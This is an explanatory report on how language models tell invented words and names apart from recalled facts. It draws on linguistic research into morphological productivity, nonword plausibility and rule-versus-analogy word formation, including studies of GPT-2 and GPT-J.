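# Separating productive generalization from factual recall inside language models

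## What is the difference between recalling an entity and producing a well-formed one?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting which piece of text is likely to come next. It learns to do this from an enormous collection of existing writing, called its training text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Much of what a model writes was already in its training text, such as the year of a battle, the author of a novel, or the spelling of "necessary". But models also write words and names that never appeared there, and these can follow every pattern of the language without referring to anything.

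Producing a well-formed word without recalling it is mostly harmless. A model could have stored "selfishness" whole, because it is a common English noun. In *Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models*, Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues (2024) studied how models turn adjectives into nouns, including adjectives such as "friquish", a nonce word (a word made up for an experiment). They checked that neither "friquish" nor the nouns it might yield occurred in the training text of their main model. If that model writes "friquishness", it must be extending a pattern shared by "selfishness", "foolishness" and many other nouns, since it has no earlier example of the word to repeat.

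Names are more troublesome because a name can be well formed without belonging to anything real. The Beatles recorded "Yellow Submarine" but no song called "Turquoise Submarine", though it would have worked nearly as well as a title. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso et al., 2024) compares these two titles. It also pairs the film *12 Angry Men* with the non-existent *20 Angry Men*, and the basketball player LeBron James with the non-existent player Wilson Brown.

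Productive generalization means applying a learned pattern to form an item that was not in the training text, such as the word "friquishness". Factual recall means producing information about a particular entity that the model stored during training, as when it gives LeBron James's year of birth. An entity is anything with a name of its own, such as a person, a song or a city. A model that gives a year of birth for Wilson Brown has generalized where the reader expects recall, and its sentence looks the same as one based on recall.

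### Four properties that come apart

People call a name "real" or "made up" as if that settled the matter, but at least four separate properties are in play.

An item is well-formed if it follows the patterns of its language. Halle (1973) gave the classic account for words in *Prolegomena to a Theory of Word Formation*. A list of morphemes (the meaningful parts of words, such as "trans", "form" and "al") and rules for combining them define the potential words of a language, and a filter narrows these down to the actual words, which Halle calls the dictionary. The rules would generate "arrivation" and "derival", and nothing is wrong with their sound, grammar or meaning, but English has "arrival" and "derivation" instead. "Ion-trans-al-at-form" is not even a potential word, because no rule puts the parts in that order. The line between possible and impossible words is not sharp, and Pierrehumbert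 (2014) remarks in *Real Words, Possible Words, and New Words* that some possible words are more possible than others.

An item is attested if it occurs at least once in a given body of text. Attestation is easy to confuse with existence, partly because researchers have good practical reasons to use one as a proxy for the other. For *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) recombined parts of real terms and names to make test items such as "entermolecule chemistry" and "Battle for Wagner". They discarded every item with an exact match in Dolma, a public collection of more than three billion documents, and counted the rest as non-existent, reasoning that technical terms and named entities tend to leave a written trace. This is a sensible filter for building a test, but attestation would be a bad definition of existence, because many real people never appear in Dolma and many things that never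 existed appear in text thousands of times. Attestation also depends on which text is searched. Dolma is the training text of the OLMo models, and other models were trained on other collections. It also changes over time. "Turquoise Submarine" has now appeared in a research paper, so a later model may well have been trained on it, even though there is still no song by that name.

Most readers care mainly about whether an entity exists in the world. Here, an entity exists if its name refers to a real person or thing, past or present.

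Finally, an entity is known to a model if the model can recall facts about it. Ferrando and colleagues tested this by asking models for attributes of players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two attributes right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong, and discarded the rest. They concede that a model might guess an attribute correctly, or know an entity but miss the particular facts they asked for. The entities came from Wikidata, a public database of facts, so an unknown entity in their data is normally a real one that the model cannot recall facts about. Human vocabularies vary in the same way. Pierrehumbert lists "trangia" among words that occur about once in ten million, and notes that some people know it and others do not.

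The table shows how the four properties combine. The last column describes what one would expect of a typical large model.

| Item | Well-formed | Attested in the training text | Exists in the world | Known to the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeBron James | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A retired teacher named once on a village website | Yes | Yes, if the site was collected | Yes | Probably not |
| A private person nobody has written about | Yes | No | Yes | No |
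| Sherlock Holmes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Wilson Brown, the invented athlete | Yes | Not as an athlete, though other people have the name | No | No |
| "Donaudampfschiffahrtsgesellschaft", taken as an English word | No | Yes | Yes, as a Danube shipping company | Probably |

The German company name comes from Halle's list of words that English speakers recognise as not English. It is well-formed in German, so well-formedness too is relative, in this case to a language.

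According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on fictional entities (2018), "our world never contained a Sherlock Holmes". Yet a model that places Holmes in Baker Street is recalling something correctly, because the stories say he lives there. Holmes is a fictional entity, established in published fiction, whereas Wilson Brown is an invented entity, a plausible name with no referent and no stories behind it. Calling both "non-existent" is accurate but obscures this difference.

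### Why a new word can be legitimate and a new name false

If a friend explains that "friquish" means "fond of cold soup", you can use "friquishness" straight away. The suffix makes the word a noun meaning "the quality of being friquish", and nothing else has to be true of the world for the word to be correct. The word may never catch on, but that wouldn't make it an error. Pierrehumbert separates the creation of a word, which one person can manage alone, from its adoption by a community, where it has to compete with other words.

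The parts of a name don't establish what it refers to, or whether it refers to anything. You can't tell from the words "Turquoise" and "Submarine" who wrote a song called "Turquoise Submarine", or whether anyone did. Someone can legitimately give a new name to a child, a song or a character in a novel, but it is an error to present a new name as the name of something that already exists. For example, "The Beatles recorded a song called 'Turquoise Submarine'" is false, even though the title is well formed.

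Philosophers disagree about how to evaluate further statements that use an empty name, such as "Wilson Brown was born in Ohio". Aristotle held that if Socrates does not exist, neither "Socrates is well" nor "Socrates is sick" is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Free Logic* (2010) describes three modern options. Negative free logic makes all such simple statements false. Neutral free logic gives them a third value, neither true nor false. Positive free logic lets some be true, at least "Wilson Brown is Wilson Brown". All three limit "there is" to things that exist, so "there is a player called Wilson Brown" is false under each. That is enough for judging a model's answers, because giving a birthplace as fact implies that the person existed.

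### How a transformer processes text

Nearly all current language models use a design called the transformer. Before the model processes text, a separate program splits it into subword tokens, units from a fixed vocabulary that are often pieces of words. "Friquishness" might become "fr", "iqu", "ish" and "ness".

At each step the model gives every subword token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The probability of a longer string follows by multiplication, as Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out:

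P(t₁, …, tₙ) = P(t₁) × P(t₂ | t₁) × … × P(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

Here t₁ is the first subword token, and the bar means "given what came before". Suppose, with made-up figures, that a model gives the four pieces of "friquishness" probabilities of 0.001, 0.0002, 0.3 and 0.6. The whole word then has a probability of about 0.00000004, which is tiny but not zero. The calculation for "selfishness" has the same form, and neither calculation includes a separate entry for "no such word" or "no such person".

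To compute these probabilities, the model first turns each subword token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers (42 in one mid-sized version of Gemma 2, a model family from Google), and each layer adds a correction to it. The hidden state is the vector for one subword token at one layer. Many papers call it the "residual stream" instead, and *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) treats the two terms as synonyms. After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state of the latest subword token into probabilities for the next one.

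Each layer makes its correction in two steps. The first, attention, moves information between positions in the text. In "LeBron James was born in", it can carry information from "James" to the final "in", where the model must predict a place. Each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so the hidden state at "LeBron" contains no information from the "James" that follows. Researchers studying a name therefore usually take the hidden state at its last subword token.

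The feed-forward layer then works on each position separately. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers often describe this layer as a memory of keys and values, in which one set of weights responds to a pattern in the hidden state and another adds the associated content. At "James", after attention has brought in information from "LeBron", such a layer might add a representation of basketball.

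Developers usually train a model in two stages. A base model has learned only to continue text, so it follows "Wilson Brown was born in" with a likely place name. A chat model is a base model trained further on instructions and conversations, which can include examples of abstention, where the model declines to answer because it lacks the knowledge. When asked where Wilson Brown was born, a chat model can reply that it has no information about such a person. Gemma 2 comes in both versions.

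### Tools for examining hidden states

A hidden state is thousands of unlabeled numbers. Researchers have several ways to find out what it contains, and some can prove much more than others.

A probe is a simple classifier trained to read one property from a model's hidden states. To build a probe for sentiment, one collects the hidden states of many favourable and unfavourable sentences, trains the classifier to separate them, and tests it on new sentences. Success shows that the hidden states contain the information, but not that the model uses it. Ferrando and colleagues also warn in their primer that the probe may have learned the task itself rather than found an answer already present. One safeguard is to train the same probe on randomised labels. If it still does well, its original score is weak evidence that the hidden states contained the answer.

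Sparse autoencoders start without a property in mind. The difficulty they address is that a model seems to pack more features into a hidden state than the state has dimensions, so that single numbers respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild each hidden state x from a large stock of directions, using only a few at a time:

x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + b

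Each d is a direction, each a is how strongly that direction is present, and b is a constant. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises using many directions at once. The directions are called latents, and there are typically 16 to 128 times as many of them as the hidden state has dimensions. Many are interpretable. For example, one might be active on words related to food. The reconstruction is never perfect, though, and Zhang and colleagues describe a tendency for broad, frequent features to crowd out specific, rare ones, which is a problem for anyone studying obscure names.

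Steering changes a model's hidden state instead of only reading it. The researcher adds a multiple of some direction to the hidden state, x + αd, and observes what the model then writes. For example, the researcher could subtract a sentiment direction and check whether a positive review becomes negative. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) counts this among the most direct tests of whether a feature influences the output or only accompanies it. Because a large enough push in any direction will disturb a model, careful experiments also add random directions of the same size as a control.

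Patching and ablation are two related interventions. Patching copies a hidden state from one run of the model into another. For example, researchers can scramble the words "Space Needle" with noise, restore a single hidden state from a clean run, and check whether the model again predicts "Seattle". Ablation removes a component or a direction, often by setting it to zero, to see what the model can no longer do.

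Probes and latents both produce scores, which are usually graded by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the probability that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1.0 is perfect. For example, suppose three known names score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two unknown names score 0.5 and 0.2. The known name scores higher in five of the six pairs of a known and an unknown name, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

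### Two questions

One question is what a model learns from existing words and names that lets it invent new ones, and why it presents some of these as fact. The other is whether its hidden states encode that an item is invented. If they do, they should differ between "Yellow Submarine" and "Turquoise Submarine" because the second song does not exist.

It is hard to show that a score tracks existence itself. A score that perfectly separates LeBron James from Wilson Brown might do so, but the two also differ in attestation and in whether the model can recall anything about them. Isolating existence requires comparing rows of the table that differ in little else, such as Sherlock Holmes with an equally famous Victorian, or Wilson Brown with a real person nobody has written about.

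## How do linguists measure the productivity of a pattern and the plausibility of a nonword?

People also form words they have never met, and linguists have spent decades measuring the productivity of the patterns they use and the plausibility of the results. Productivity is how readily a pattern, such as adding the suffix "-ness" to form a noun, yields new words. Researchers usually measure the plausibility of a single string, such as "blick", by asking people how much it sounds like a word of their language.

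### Three measures of productivity

The obvious way to measure a pattern's productivity is to count the different words that follow it (type frequency), not their total occurrences (token frequency). English has thousands of verbs with a past tense in "-ed" and only a few like "keep/kept", and "-ed" is the ending speakers give to new verbs. Baayen, in *Corpus linguistics in morphology*, shows why total occurrences mislead, using 1,600 English verbs. The 146 irregular verbs occurred about 1.79 million times in one corpus, and the 1,454 regular ones 0.73 million times. By total occurrences, the irregular patterns would look more than twice as productive as "-ed".

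Baayen calls the number of different words with an affix its realized productivity. This number reflects how speakers used the affix in the past, which can be a poor guide to how they use it now. The Dutch suffix "-ster" makes nouns for women who do something ("verpleegster", a female nurse), and the prefix "ver-" makes verbs. A corpus of 42 million words contains 985 different words with "ver-" and only 370 with "-ster". Yet Dutch speakers can easily think of new words with "-ster" and struggle to think of any with "ver-".

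Baayen's other two measures use hapaxes, the words that occur exactly once in the corpus. Expanding productivity is the share of all the corpus's hapaxes that contain the affix:

P* = (hapaxes with the affix) / (all hapaxes in the corpus)

Potential productivity divides the same hapaxes by something else:

P = n₁ / N

Here n₁ is the number of hapaxes with the affix, and N is the total number of occurrences of words with the affix. The prefix "ver-" has more hapaxes than "-ster" (274 against 161), so P* also ranks it higher. Only P, which is 0.031 for "-ster" and 0.001 for "ver-", matches speakers' intuitions. In a direct test, Baayen gave people five minutes to list words with a particular affix, and they came up with many more new words with "-ster" than with "ver-".

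Two invented suffixes make the arithmetic easier to follow. Suppose a corpus has 10,000 hapaxes in all.

| | "-osk" | "-vel" |
|---|---|---|
| Different words | 600 | 120 |
| Total occurrences, N | 40,000 | 800 |
| Hapaxes, n₁ | 80 | 40 |
| Expanding productivity, P* | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| Potential productivity, P | 0.002 | 0.05 |

"-osk" has more words and a higher P*, while "-vel" has a P 25 times as high. The two measures differ because P* estimates the chance that a new word in the corpus ends in the given suffix, while P estimates the chance that the next word with that suffix is new. One in twenty of the next "-vel" words should be new, against one in five hundred "-osk" words. But "-osk" words are fifty times as common, so a longer corpus would add more new words in "-osk".

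### Why words seen once predict words not yet seen

The Good-Turing estimate justifies using words seen once to draw conclusions about words never seen. I. J. Good and Alan Turing developed it while breaking codes at Bletchley Park during the Second World War.

If we shuffle all N occurrences of words with the suffix, the last one is a word that hasn't appeared earlier exactly when that word occurs only once, which makes it a hapax. Since n₁ of the N occurrences are hapaxes, the chance of this is n₁/N. The next occurrence after the corpus ends is in almost the same position as the last one in the shuffled list, so n₁/N is also roughly the chance that it will be a new word.

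The algebra makes the assumptions visible. Let pᵢ be the probability that an occurrence is word i, and suppose that these probabilities never change and that each occurrence is independent of the others. Word i is missing from all N occurrences with probability (1 − pᵢ)ᴺ. The chance that the next occurrence is a word not yet seen is therefore

P(new) = Σ pᵢ (1 − pᵢ)ᴺ

where Σ means adding up over all possible words with the suffix. Word i occurs exactly once with probability N pᵢ (1 − pᵢ)ᴺ⁻¹, because its single occurrence could fall in any of N places. Adding these up gives the expected number of hapaxes, E(n₁), and dividing by N gives

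E(n₁) / N = Σ pᵢ (1 − pᵢ)ᴺ⁻¹

The two sums differ only by a factor of (1 − pᵢ) in each term. For rare words that factor is almost 1, and common words contribute almost nothing to either sum because they are almost certain to occur more than once. So n₁/N is a good estimate of the chance that the next word is new.

*Good-Turing Frequency Estimation Without Tears* (Gale and Sampson, 1995) applies the estimate to patterns of consonants and vowels in recorded English speech. The sample had 30,902 strings, and 120 patterns occurred once. The estimated chance that the next string would have an unseen pattern was therefore 120/30,902, or 0.0039, so about 39 such strings would be expected in another ten thousand. The method gives the total probability of all unseen patterns, but not how many there are or how to divide the probability among them. The same quantity appears in a theoretical lower bound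 on hallucination, the tendency of language models to state falsehoods as fact.

"New" here only means new to the corpus. Baayen stresses that some hapaxes are words English speakers have used for centuries, and that they serve as a statistical tool rather than a list of recent coinages. P falls as a corpus grows, so it is safest to compare values from the same corpus. P also can't be compared across word classes, because nouns and verbs differ in how often they occur overall. For example, *Defining New Words in Corpus Data* (Nishimoto, 2004) cites values from an 18-million-word corpus in which P was 0.00007 for the verb suffix "-ize" and 0.0007 for the noun suffix "-ity", but this doesn't show that "-ity" is ten times as productive. The same corpus had similar numbers of words in the noun suffixes "-ness" (497) and "-ity" (405), but P was 0.0044 for "-ness", about six times the value for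 "-ity". The P values are closer than the word counts to linguists' sense that "-ness" is much more productive.

### Where the assumptions fail

A word's probability varies from document to document. "Causee", a technical term from the study of syntax, occurs nine times in the written part of the British National Corpus, all in one document. Most English speakers would find it new, but a count of hapaxes (words that occur only once) would miss it. Nishimoto instead divides the documents at random into two halves and counts a word as new if it appears in only one of them. By this measure, "-ish" and "-ness" ranked near the top of twelve suffixes and "-th" (as in "warmth") ranked at the bottom. As a control, Nishimoto also scored nouns that merely end in the letters "ch", such as "church". Their score was 0.139, just below the 0.145 of the real suffix "-ment", so part of any such score is noise.

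Pierrehumbert and Granell (2018), in *On hapax legomena and morphological productivity*, tested hapaxes on a much larger scale. They studied 68 prefixes and 65 suffixes in a 1.24-billion-word copy of Wikipedia. For each affix, they counted the different words that occur between 2 and 11 times in the whole corpus, such as "anti-badware" and "garlic-like", and treated this count as the affix's true productivity. They tried to predict it from more frequent words and from the hapaxes in small random samples of the corpus.

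Hapaxes from a sample of only three million words predicted productivity well, although the full corpus was 400 times larger. Words that occurred more than 600 times in Wikipedia predicted it badly, explaining at most 40% of the variation between affixes, while the best predictions explained over 85%. The quality of the predictions depended on how rare the words were. Pierrehumbert and Granell also selected words by their frequency in the full corpus, whether or not they were hapaxes in a sample, and equally rare words predicted productivity about equally well.

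Pierrehumbert and Granell argue that the success of hapaxes as a guide to productivity can't come from the Good-Turing assumptions, because it depends on the words that violate them. Hapaxes such as "interaural" and "piquette" recur many times within articles on hearing and on wine, and are absent almost everywhere else. Earlier researchers had supposed that hapaxes are so rare that writers mostly make them up on the spot, each with some constant probability. The typical hapax in the three-million-word samples ranked about 187,000th in frequency among Wikipedia's words. By one estimate, a 60-year-old with an exceptionally large vocabulary knows about 96,000 words, counting inflected forms. So these are words that some writers use regularly and others have never seen. It is still unclear why they are the best guide to productivity. Pierrehumbert and Granell suggest that rare words may make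 more of an impression on learners, or that groups of specialists extend the patterns typical of their field.

Their test used hapax counts and P*, so it doesn't directly support P. It also predicted which words appear in print, not which words people can invent. For example, "-ville" was 17 times as productive as "-shire" in this corpus, but Wikipedia asks its editors to support articles with published sources, so they must have coined few, if any, of those names. An editor who writes a rare name in "-ville" is almost certainly recalling or copying it, and we can't use a count of rare words to distinguish that from productive generalization.

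Some evidence suggests that whether people recall a complex word whole or build or analyse it from its parts depends on how common the word is relative to its base. According to Baayen, people are more likely to rely on a stored memory of the whole word in cases like "illegible", which is more common than "legible", and on the rule in cases like "illiberal", which is rarer than "liberal". How often an affix's words are rarer than their bases also helps to predict P. Across 80 English word-formation patterns, relative frequency alone accounts for 41% of the variance in the logarithm of P. On this account, people most easily extend an affix to new words when they regularly have to break down the words that contain it.

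### Why some regular words are missing

A single productivity figure for a suffix hides large differences between the words it can attach to. In *Recalibrating Productivity*, Bauer, Beliaeva and Tarasova counted the nouns in "-ity" and "-ness" in a large corpus of American English, grouping them by the ending of the base adjective.

| Ending of the adjective | Nouns in "-ity" | Nouns in "-ness" |
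|---|---|---|
| "-ble" (stable) | Over 1,000 | 81 |
| "-ic" (toxic) | 410 | 35 |
| "-ous" (curious) | 133 | 435 |
| "-ful" (useful) | 0 | 154 |
| "-ish" (foolish) | 0 | 138 |

A noun like "foolishity" is therefore much less plausible than the overall productivity of "-ity" would suggest. Most of the words in these counts are well established, so the counts partly reflect the habits of earlier speakers. Still, English speakers learn something about these combinations as well as about each suffix.

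Other words are missing because of blocking, in which an existing word with the same meaning keeps a regular new one out of use. "Arrivation", from Halle's list of potential words, would mean the same as "arrival". English has "curiosity" from "curious" but not "gloriosity" from "glorious", because speakers already have "glory". Frequency seems to strengthen the effect. Baayen notes that common irregular forms like "kept" resist replacement by regular ones, and attributes this to how often people use them.

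Blocking isn't absolute, though. In 2001 an engineering firm described a building in Harare that could "capture night-time coolth" and release it the next day. Baayen uses this example to argue that even "-th", the textbook case of an unproductive suffix, can form a new word, although this is extremely unlikely. "Coolness" did not block "coolth" here, perhaps because the engineers wanted a word for a quantity that could be stored, like "warmth".

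Finally, an accidental gap is a form that breaks no rule and has no established rival, but that nobody has adopted. The classic example is "blick". *A Maximum Entropy Model of Phonotactics and Phonotactic Learning* (Hayes and Wilson, 2008) begins from a distinction that Chomsky and Halle drew in 1965 between "brick", which is a word, "blick", which is not but could be, and "bnick", which English speakers reject.

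Speakers judge the plausibility of nonwords by degrees, whereas the traditional theory drew a sharp line between accidental gaps and impossible forms. Olejarczuk and Kapatsinski (2016) describe a typical ordering in which "blick" sounds best, followed by "dwick", "bnick" and "lbick". Hayes and Wilson report that such gradual differences have appeared in every experiment that let people rate these kinds of forms on a scale.

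### What makes a nonword sound plausible

Part of the answer is how common its sequences of sounds are. Linguists call the patterns that govern these sequences phonotactics. A simple model estimates the probability of each sound given the one before it. Albright (2007), in *Gradient phonological acceptability as a grammatical effect*, gives the calculation:

P(b | a) = (number of times a is followed by b) / (number of times a is followed by anything)

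The probability of a whole word is the product of these values, including the chance that a word begins with its first sound and ends after its last. The calculation resembles the one a language model makes for subword tokens, except that it looks back only one sound. A single unattested pair makes the product zero, but people judge such words less harshly, so many researchers average the values instead.

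Hayes and Wilson use weighted constraints. Each time a form violates a constraint, it incurs a penalty equal to the constraint's weight, and its relative probability is e raised to minus the total penalty. In their toy example, the constraint against beginning with a vowel has a weight of 3, and the constraint against ending in a consonant has a weight of 2. A form that violates neither scores 1.00, one that only ends in a consonant scores e⁻² = 0.14, and one that only begins with a vowel scores e⁻³ = 0.05. A form that violates both would score e⁻⁵, or 0.007. Their program finds the constraints and weights from a list of existing words, using no examples of impossible words. They report that a grammar learned this way accurately predicted people's judgments in an experiment.

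A nonword can also sound plausible because it resembles particular words. Its neighbours are usually the words that differ from it by one sound. "Droff" has "drop", "prof" and "trough", among others. "Drusp" has none, although it is obviously close to "trust" and "dusk". To deal with such cases, Bailey and Hahn proposed adding up the similarity of a nonword to every word in the vocabulary:

support = Σ (weight of the word) × e^(−d/s)

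Here d is the distance between the nonword and the existing word, s sets how quickly support fades with distance, and the weight depends on how common the existing word is. In Albright's version, the closest word to "zin" is "zen", at a distance of 0.609, and the closest to "snulp" is "snub", at 1.260. With s set to 1 and the weights ignored, "zen" contributes 0.54 to "zin" and "snub" contributes 0.28 to "snulp".

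The effects of sound sequences and neighbours are hard to separate, because a sequence is common when many words contain it. Bailey and Hahn (1998), in *Determinants of Wordlikeness*, asked ten psychology students to rate 293 one-syllable nonwords, mixed with real words, from 1 to 9. A typical question was "Does *minth* sound like a typical word of English?" Measures of sound sequence explained about 9% of the variance in the ratings. The number of neighbours also explained 9%, with little overlap, but the two together explained only 17%. The sample of raters was also small.

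In a second study in 2001, Bailey and Hahn again found that neighbours and sound sequences both mattered, but neighbours mattered more. According to Albright, adding sound sequences improved their model by only 6 to 9%. Albright reanalysed their ratings along with a set that he and Hayes had collected. Neighbours had a slightly larger effect in the Bailey and Hahn ratings, while the Albright and Hayes ratings showed mainly an effect of sound sequences. He concluded that the available data probably underestimate the effect of sound sequences. The relative size of the two effects seems to depend a good deal on which nonwords the experimenter chooses.

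Needle, Pierrehumbert and Hay, in *Phonotactic and Morphological Effects in the Acceptability of Pseudowords*, therefore used a far wider range of items. ("Pseudoword" is the usual term in psychology for what this report calls a nonword.) They generated 8,400 strings of four to seven sounds, from "hanch" and "swong" to deliberately illegal ones like "nftcngick". In an online study, 1,440 native speakers of American English each rated 140 strings on a five-point scale for how English they sounded, which gave 24 ratings per string. Sequences of two and of three sounds both predicted the ratings. Having at least one neighbour added about 0.6 to 0.75 points. But 79% of the strings had no neighbours, and only five of the seven-sound strings had any, so neighbours can't explain much about longer words.

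Nonwords can seem more plausible when they contain recognisable parts. Needle and colleagues noticed that the strings people rated higher than the model predicted often contained real words or suffixes. Among strings of five to seven sounds, those that split completely into two English words, such as "sellfilth" and "hypodeck", gained between 0.8 and 1.15 points, whether or not the two words made sense together. A single embedded word with some letters left over added 0.3 to 0.4 points. The researchers found this pattern while exploring their data and tested it on the same ratings, so it needs confirmation from a new set of strings.

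They do have some supporting evidence from real words. In an older collection of familiarity ratings, they looked at the rarest English words, those with a recorded frequency of 1. The median rating on a seven-point scale was 4.8 for words with no recognisable parts and 5.8 for words made up entirely of recognisable parts. People apparently feel that they know a word partly because they know its parts.

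In a lexical decision task, participants see a string on a screen and press one button if it is a word and another if it isn't. Needle and colleagues cite a 1988 study by Caramazza, Laudanna and Romani in which people were slower and less accurate at rejecting nonwords that contained real morphemes. People have no mental list of nonwords, so they have to reject a string like "sellfilth" by failing to find the whole string in memory. A plausible explanation of the delay is that finding "sell" and "filth" interferes with this decision.

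### Do nonwords mean anything?

In *Meaning Beyond Lexicality*, de Varda, Gatti and colleagues (2024) asked whether nonwords such as "knackets" and "boppies" bring particular ideas to a reader's mind. If a noun's meaning is the set of things it refers to, these two words mean the same, because both sets are empty. The researchers began with 5,640 definitions that participants in an earlier experiment had made up for 499 nonwords. One participant, for example, defined "sibre" as a musical instrument similar to a flute.

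To test whether the definitions were more than random guesses, the researchers first removed each nonword from its own definition and discarded any definition that still shared a subword token with it. They then averaged a language model's vectors for the subword tokens of each nonword, did the same for the words of each definition, and measured how closely the two averages pointed in the same direction. In 17 of the 18 models tested, nonwords were significantly closer to their own definitions than to those of other nonwords.

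They then preregistered a second study. Two hundred participants defined 400 nonwords and 400 familiar words, with ten definitions for each. The nonwords had no suffix-like endings longer than one letter, so obvious suffixes could not produce the result. Given a definition, the largest version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, ranked the correct nonword first out of 400 in 0.55% of cases (0.25% by chance) and in the top twenty in 7.8% (5% by chance). For real words, the figures were 5.6% and 31%.

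The effect is real but very small, and we can infer almost nothing from most definitions about which nonword was being defined. It is also unclear where the shared associations come from. For example, GPT-2 splits "arwarts" into "ar" and "warts", and a reader who thinks of a skin disease may simply have noticed "warts" too. The participants had no facts about these words to recall, so any agreement must have come from the words' resemblance to others they knew.

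## Do models form new words by rule or by analogy with stored words?

There are two classic accounts of how a speaker or a language model forms a word it has never encountered. It may have learned a rule, such as "add '-ness' to an adjective ending in '-ish'", which applies without reference to any particular word. Or it may work by analogy, comparing the new adjective with stored ones like "selfish" and "foolish" and adding the same suffix they take.

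### The words GPT-2 coined

McCoy, Smolensky and colleagues (2021), in *How much do language models copy from their training data?*, first had to check that models coin words at all. They chose GPT-2 because it had the largest training text they could get hold of, 7.7 billion words from web pages. They gave it the openings of 1,000 pages it had not seen and let it write about 1,100 subword tokens after each. A word counted as novel only if it appeared neither in the training text nor earlier in the same document. (They called their set of analyses RAVEN, after Poe's bird, which may or may not be repeating something it once heard.)

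About one word in 450 was novel, the same rate as in the human-written continuations of those pages. Examples include "IKEA-ness" and "Swissified". Searching the training text was necessary because people are bad at guessing what such a large collection contains. For example, GPT-2's training text included mistaken regular forms, such as "becomed" and "teached", for all 92 basic irregular verbs of English.

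McCoy and colleagues judged 96% of GPT-2's novel words to be well-formed, compared with 99% of those in the human text. GPT-2 got 72 of 74 new plurals right, missing only "1099es" and "SQLes". Its other mistakes included "752th" and "headswaters". Only 28% of its new acronyms fitted the phrase they were meant to abbreviate, compared with 81% in the human text. For example, it abbreviated "Extremely Large Interactive Neutrino Experiment" as "ELIGO". GPT-2 also made more errors of meaning than of form, such as describing an optional "no-knockout" version of something that was there "so you can actually be knocked out".

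GPT-2 put quotation marks around only 1.9% of its novel words, but that is well above the 0.15% rate for all its words, and human writers do much the same. McCoy and colleagues suggest that GPT-2 might encode some version of the concept "novel word". A simpler possibility is that coinages like "un-competition" often look odd, and GPT-2 learned to put quotation marks around odd-looking words without encoding whether they are new.

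Most of GPT-2's coinages could have come from either a rule or an analogy. "Elephants" might be "elephant" plus "-s", or it might be "giraffes" with one animal swapped for another. A few cases are clearer. After the unknown abbreviation "LHAW" appeared in a document, GPT-2 wrote "LHAWs", which looks like a rule, since the model had no stored knowledge of what "LHAW" resembles. After "torero", a bullfighter, appeared in another document, it produced "tearro", "tornro" and "tearingros". No rule of English adds "-ro" to a verb, so this looks like analogy. McCoy and colleagues suspect that GPT-2 does both, but a handful of examples can't show how often it does either.

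### A rule learner and an exemplar model

Hofmann and colleagues (*PNAS*, 2025) looked for words on which the two accounts differ. They mainly studied GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters whose training text, the Pile, is public. They generated 50 made-up adjectives for each of four endings, including "tegornable", "friquish", "cormasive" and "momogorous". For each adjective, they compared the probabilities GPT-J assigned to the nouns ending in "-ity" and "-ness", such as "cormasivity" and "cormasiveness". They averaged the results over twelve prompts, which ranged from a bare "Noun:" to an explicit instruction.

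They then ran the same adjectives through two much simpler programs, both trained on the adjectives and nouns in the Pile. One of them, the Minimal Generalization Learner (MGL), builds rules from single pairs, such as "sensitive" and "sensitivity". It merges pairs that share sounds into broader and broader rules, such as "add '-ity' after '-tive'". Each rule has a score based on how often it holds among the words it could apply to. Given a new adjective, the program applies only the matching rule with the highest score.

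The Generalized Context Model (GCM) stores every adjective-noun pair as an exemplar, a remembered instance, and has no rules. Like Bailey and Hahn's measure of plausibility, it adds up a new item's similarity to stored words, but it keeps separate totals for adjectives whose nouns end in "-ness" and those whose nouns end in "-ity". It then picks the suffix with the larger total.

Each program has two versions. One counts each distinct word once (type frequency), and the other counts every occurrence (token frequency). The table gives the share of nonce adjectives on which each program agreed with GPT-J. Random guessing would agree about half the time.

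| Ending | Rules, types | Rules, tokens | Exemplars, types | Exemplars, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "-able" | 89.3% | 89.3% | 89.3% | 89.3% |
| "-ish" | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| "-ive" | 65.8% | 66.2% | 62.2% | 68.8% |
| "-ous" | 65.7% | 61.3% | 61.0% | 70.3% |

The first two rows can't distinguish rules from analogy. Nearly all "-able" adjectives in the Pile take "-ity" and all "-ish" adjectives take "-ness", so both programs always give those answers. Many earlier studies of rules in language models used regular patterns like these, such as subject-verb agreement. For "-ive" and "-ous", where real adjectives vary in which suffix they take, the exemplar model that counts occurrences came closest to GPT-J.

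The rule learner and the exemplar model can give different nouns for the nonce adjective "pepulative". Among adjectives in "-lative", the Pile has 88 different nouns in "-ity" and 27 in "-ness". The best-scoring rule that fits is "add '-ity' after '-tive'", so both versions of the rule learner give "pepulativity". The exemplar model gives the same answer if it counts each word once. But some of the closest neighbours have very common nouns in "-ness". "Manipulativeness" occurs 1,544 times and "manipulativity" 26 times. These two cancel out if each word counts once, but "manipulativeness" has 59 times the weight if every occurrence counts. With enough neighbours like this, the exemplar model gives "pepulativeness", which GPT-J also preferred.

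### Are regular words an exception?

GPT-J might still use rules for regular endings and analogy for variable ones, as some linguists have proposed that people do. Hofmann and colleagues tested this with real words. On the traditional view, a speaker who has the rule for "-ness" does not need to store "selfishness", so the word's frequency should not matter.

The first test compared GPT-J's choices of noun with its training data, the Pile, for nearly 49,000 adjectives with ten different endings. GPT-J preferred the noun that was more common there for 89.5% of the adjectives. Agreement was almost perfect for "-less" and "-ish". It was still 84% for "-ive", where the ending alone is a poor guide, so GPT-J must have stored something about many individual nouns.

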